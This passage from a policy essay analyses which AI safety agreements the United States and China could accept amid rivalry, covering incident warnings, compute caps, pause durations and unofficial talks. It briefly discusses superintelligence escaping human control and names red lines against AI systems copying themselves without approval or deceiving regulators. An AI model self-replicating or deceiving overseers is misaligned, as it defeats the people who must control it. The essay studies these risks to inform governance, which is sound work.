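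The rule also assumes that the danger threatens both sides equally. If an accident would do 10 units of harm to the follower and only 4 to the leader, a leader with an r of 0.5 has no reason to help prevent it, even when helping would not weaken its position, because 4 is less than half of 10.

### Six candidates

These agreements run roughly from the least to the most costly in relative power:

| Agreement | What both gain | Who may lose position | What a rival could misuse | What someone has to check |
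|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Less chance of treating an accident as an attack | The side that admits a weakness | Details of a flaw that still works; a false warning that covers an attack | Little, since the receiver can examine its own networks |
| Human control of weapons | Less chance that a machine's error starts a war | Hardly anyone for nuclear launch; the side with better automation in fast conventional fighting | The other side's slower reactions | Software and procedures that neither military will show |
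| Keeping dangerous capabilities from small groups | Fewer man-made epidemics and cyberattacks | Companies that publish their models, including many Chinese ones | Lists of dangerous abilities to look for | Published models, which anyone can test; the security of closed ones |
| Sharing test methods | Earlier warning of dangerous models | The side with better methods | Techniques that draw out a model's best performance | Whether companies run the tests and act on them |
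| Limits on computing power | Slower growth of the most capable systems | The side with more and better chips | What inspectors learn inside data centres | Chips, electricity use and training runs |
| A joint halt to superintelligence | Less chance of losing control of AI or fighting over it | The leader, which can't use its lead, and the follower, which can't catch up | Time for secret research | All of the above, for as long as the halt lasts |

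Incident warnings could survive the rivalry most easily, because a state gives up so little relative power by agreeing to them that even a modest D is enough. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States kept chip export controls out of the discussion when Bessent proposed the warnings in September. China could therefore accept the warnings without dropping its objection to the controls.

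The difficulty is making the warnings useful. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government that had just launched a cyberattack could use the channel to claim it was an accident, and the other side would have to decide within hours whether to believe that. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. Routine exchanges about minor incidents would probably help, since each side could compare what it was told with what it later found out.

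States that feel secure also give up little by agreeing to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep such an agreement. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state that fears a surprise attack on its leaders has an obvious reason to automate retaliation. Its promise therefore becomes less reliable as it loses confidence that its forces would survive.

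In conventional fighting, a side that waits for a person to approve each shot could lose a battle between drones, so c is much larger. Neither side can see whether the other's weapons have an automatic setting. A rule requiring human approval only to begin an operation would be easier to keep than one covering every shot, but it would prevent fewer accidents.

Both governments want to keep biological and cyber weapons out of the hands of small groups. An agreement to do so would mainly burden companies that publish their models, but those models are unusually easy to check. An American laboratory can test a published Chinese model without anyone's permission, while testing a closed model requires its owner's cooperation.

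### What the two countries' documents have in common

Agreement is easier when both sides already recognise the danger. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, for evidence of such shared recognition. The documents, collected in April 2024, include laws, technical standards, company white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people, which makes their evidence more useful than a comparison of summit speeches.

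They read the documents in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them then independently rated how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
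| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; failure in unusual conditions; unexplainable decisions | Testing models, including by deliberate attack; outside audits; licensing; labelling AI-made content |
| Weak | Privacy | Limits on data and computing power; risk assessments; disclosure; legal liability; trial schemes |

The overlap between the United States and China on biological and chemical weapons was fairly strong, but they approached the subject differently. In American documents, the question was how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do with the internet. A Chinese state-linked institute tested whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, and classified this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The two governments could therefore agree to "test for dangerous capabilities" and then test for different things.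 A Chinese standard mentioned biological and chemical weapons in 2024, but a later draft dropped the reference.

The two countries agree most on matters that barely affect the rivalry. Both want reliable products, and helping each other get them would give away little, but it would also do little to prevent a catastrophe. Limits on computing power might do much more, but agreement on them was weak. This is roughly what the acceptance condition predicts, although the condition depends on what governments want, whereas the study measured what they and their companies write.

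The American evidence is also out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many from an order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese evidence showed only some concern about AI evading human control, though the *Qiushi* essay of November 2026 suggests that this concern has since grown.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to test for capabilities that threaten national security and how to keep advanced models from non-state groups, including by preventing theft. They would leave the safety of ordinary commercial products to technical standards bodies. They acknowledge that finding common ground doesn't show where talks would be most valuable.

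### What a rival could do with shared research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four risks of cooperation: joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other secrets, or let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They assessed these risks in four areas of safety research, using argument and past cases rather than measurement.

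The researchers judged two areas easier than the others. One is research on how to verify claims about an AI system or a data centre. A device that confirms how much computing power a company used doesn't make anyone's model better. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's hardware and security, and a rival that helped design the device might know how to fool it. The researchers suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side had agreed in advance how much the other could see.

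Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, are the other area where agreement is easier, because they mostly record what both sides already know. But a government may push for a standard that suits its own companies.

Shared infrastructure is harder, because computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous systems. Joint work on evaluations is also harder, because testers have to get the best performance out of a model to find out whether it could help build a weapon, and the same techniques may make it more useful. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built this instruction into some products. A test of hacking ability can also reveal which attacks a government knows about.

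Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices. If that means comparing procedures, it is close to the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues consider relatively safe. Running each other's tests on each other's models would be much riskier.

Rendall and colleagues are more optimistic about sharing solutions. They argue that no state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish any method that prevents this. Both papers cite the early 1960s, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The basic design was simple enough to explain without giving away other secrets, and the devices did not make weapons more powerful.

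Some AI safety methods, such as training a model on people's judgements of its answers, can make the model both better behaved and more useful. An American official could fear that China would use such a method mainly to build more competitive products. The case for sharing a method is strongest when it prevents loss of control without improving the model much, and when the rival is unlikely to discover it soon on its own.

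### Limits on computing power

Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of chips, which are easier to count than ideas. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty between China and the NATO countries that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. By the figure Finke uses, American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States would therefore usually be the leader in the acceptance condition, and a cap would prevent it from using its advantage in chips to keep its lead.

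China might also object to a cap on the size of training runs. A cap at the level of today's largest American run would restrain only the United States at first, but one at China's present level could preserve much of the American lead. Because the level determines which country loses ground, each government has a reason to argue for the level that suits it while talking only about safety.

A cap on computing power also wouldn't stop progress. Finke notes that better training data and algorithms would keep improving models that stayed below it. If one country is better at algorithms and the other at building data centres, the cap favours the first, even if it looks fair.

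Both governments would also want to know how the treaty ends. Finke examined eight earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found that none specified when its goal would be achieved and the treaty would lapse. They mostly covered states that wanted to leave early. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out when development can safely continue. Finke would also let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice.

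The notice period is meant to protect signatories if an outsider suddenly starts to catch up, since the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. It would also give each signatory some warning that the other was leaving. But it wouldn't help against a signatory that stayed in the treaty and cheated. Finke assumes that the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation, which is a weak penalty between two states that already distrust each other.

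### Whether a lead is worth racing for

How much a government will give up for a joint halt depends on how valuable it thinks a lead would be. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete hard to build superintelligence first. He believed superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance, so losing to an authoritarian state would be intolerable. He also argued that a lead would help with safety, because the United States could use part of it to make its systems controllable and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

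Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan assumes China would not attack while it still could, and that Washington would slow down once it was ahead. They also doubt that there is much of a race yet. They write that China's public conduct doesn't suggest an all-out effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a path to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment, which is some evidence against their view, though a company's ambitions aren't necessarily its government's.

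Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attack the case for racing from the inside. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly want to survive. On those assumptions, they argue, a race endangers the state that runs it in three ways:

- **War.** If an American project would leave China defenceless, China has a strong reason to sabotage or bomb it before it is finished. Stealing the results would be the alternative, so the United States would face either an attack or a rival that keeps pace.
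- **Loss of control.** A system strong enough to defeat any army would also be strong enough to defeat its makers. It would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.
- **Tyranny.** The few people who controlled the system could overpower their fellow citizens as well as foreigners, so winning the race might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

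Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would rather hold back if the other does, and would race only because it expects the other to. They call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with made-up payoffs. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would not produce the dilemma they describe.)

| Payoff to one state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 10 | 0 |
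| **It races** | 2 | 1 |

A state that cares only about its own payoff should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 percent chance that the rival will too. Rivalry raises that threshold, because each state also subtracts a fraction r of the rival's payoff from its own. At r = 0.5, mutual restraint is worth 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the chance has to be above 33 percent. At r = 0.8, mutual restraint is worth only 2, the same as racing alone. Above that, each state prefers to race whatever the other does, even though both would be better off holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust won't solve it. Katzke and Futerman avoid this problem by assuming that states want safety, not dominance, so their argument works much better for governments that fear the risks than for those with ambitions to dominate.

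They also admit that a fearful government may race. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead. Inspections that cut the chance of China building one to 5 percent would reverse the decision, and so would evidence that raised the chance of losing control to 30 percent.

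Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state that saw a rival close to a decisive lead could sabotage its project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. If every state knew this, none would try to seize dominance. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They worried that without such restraint, officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

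Deterrence is attractive because it needs neither a treaty nor trust, but each side must be able to see how close the other is to building dangerous AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. A government might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. It would also have to guess whether a strike on a data centre would start a larger war. Agreed warning lines and a count of chips would make deterrence safer, so its supporters have reason to want some of the same arrangements as people who favour a treaty.

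Analysts also disagree about whether the winner of a race to superintelligence would dominate its rivals. Some fear that the winner could find an enemy's submarines or build a perfect missile defence. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems. If he is right, a lead is worth less, and states have less reason to race for one or to bomb a rival to stop it from gaining one.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines these disputes in one model. Two states each choose whether to race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or to pause, which avoids that risk. Their choices depend on how far one leads the other, the advantage of winning, how severe a catastrophe would be and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible. If both think a catastrophe would be severe enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it would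 be less severe, they may race even though they expect it to end badly, especially when they are almost level. In another case, the leader pauses and the follower races, because the follower fears catastrophe less and sees a chance to overtake.

Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive, since neither side can count on winning, but doubt about whether it is dangerous makes a pause less attractive. The researchers argue that concern about losing control is rising, citing statements by scientists and polls in which most Americans oppose building superintelligence until it is safe. This is encouraging for supporters of a pause, but polls of Americans are weak evidence of what advisers to Trump or Xi believe.

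### How long a halt could last

Amodei has moved some way between these camps. In 2024 he wanted democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

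Plan A, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes such a freeze. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and companies train models only in data centres the inspectors have audited.

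Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long a pause like this could hold. In Gan's model, the follower learns partly from its own research and partly from the leader's. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, so it slows down. A follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch up. This supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument, since a leader can stop for longer than its lead suggests without being caught, though not indefinitely.

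If both countries pause AI development, each can still gain by continuing in secret. Monitoring has to make that unattractive, and both will accept it only if the burden is smaller than what they gain from the pause. Companies keep installing chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating after two years has far more computing power than one that starts on the first day, and the other side has less time to find out and respond.

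In Gan's main example, computing power doubles every six months. The time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Once it drops below about 6.9 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth. The results depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | How long both sides have reason to keep the pause |
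|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | No time at all |

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and took several of the other figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these examples are not forecasts. Even so, none of them comes close to the five years in Plan A. Since growth in computing power limits how long a pause lasts, one that also stopped the two countries from adding chips should last longer. But it would cost their chip and data centre industries much more, and inspectors would have to find new factories as well as secret training runs.

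Monitoring is probably also a greater burden than in the model, which includes only the resources spent on it. Gan notes that the openness needed to verify an arms agreement can itself threaten a state's security. A Chinese general may worry more about what inspectors will see than about paying them. If that worry weighed as much as the monetary cost, the total burden would double, and there would be no pause in Gan's main example.

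Even if no one cheats, a halt might not last forever. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, a halt would be worth having mainly for the safety research done during it. Gan finds that this research also makes a halt last longer.

### What unofficial talks can add

Diplomats who ask why a rival holds a position usually get the official reason. Scientists and former officials can speak a little more freely in unofficial talks, often called Track II, because nothing they say commits their government. They can discuss several explanations of a position without insisting on one.

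Suppose Chinese officials refuse to let foreigners inspect their data centres. Each possible reason for the refusal suggests a different offer:

| If the officials refuse because they | They should be more interested in |
|---|---|
| Fear that inspectors will discover military secrets | Sealed meters that report only how much computing a data centre does |
| Want to catch up before anyone freezes the order | A cap above China's current level that already restrains the United States |
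| Doubt that the danger is serious | A joint experiment, with the result deciding whether talks continue |
| Resent being inspected by Americans | Equal inspections in both countries by a third party |

Participants can discuss all four offers as hypotheticals and see which change the conversation. If none does, the refusal probably has another cause, or the experts on the other side don't feel free to discuss it. The same method would work on Amodei's condition that China must join any freeze. Someone who sincerely wants a freeze and someone who expects China to refuse could both state that condition. Asking each what inspections they would accept in American data centres would help tell them apart.

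Unofficial groups can also draft options that don't depend on trust. One is a contingent agreement, like the payments for low water in the dam example. Suppose a halt would spare each side a loss of 15 if superintelligence is dangerous, but a sceptical leader thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it is. D is then 5, and at r = 0.5 the leader refuses to give up an advantage of 2. But it might sign a promise to halt only if an agreed test shows the danger. If the test is positive, D is 15 and the leader would give up an advantage of as much as 5; otherwise it doesn't have to give up anything.

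The test would have to show the danger while there was still time to act, and both sides would have to believe the result. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would work hard to meet the letter of any such condition, regardless of its purpose. Designing a test that is hard to game is technical work that scientists from both countries can start before either government agrees to use the test.

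Chinese and Western scientists have begun some of this work through the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing, they agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and deceiving regulators. At a later meeting in Venice, they discussed methods of verification. Siddiqui and colleagues think such talks show that the governments could reach a first consensus on what to test for. They suggest that other unofficial groups compare their experience with computing-power thresholds and model registration.

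These groups can't make either government accept anything, and scientists who choose to attend are probably more worried about AI than the officials they report to. Their agreement may therefore overstate how much common ground the two states have. But governments can still take up a draft later if they change their minds, as they did with the limited test ban.
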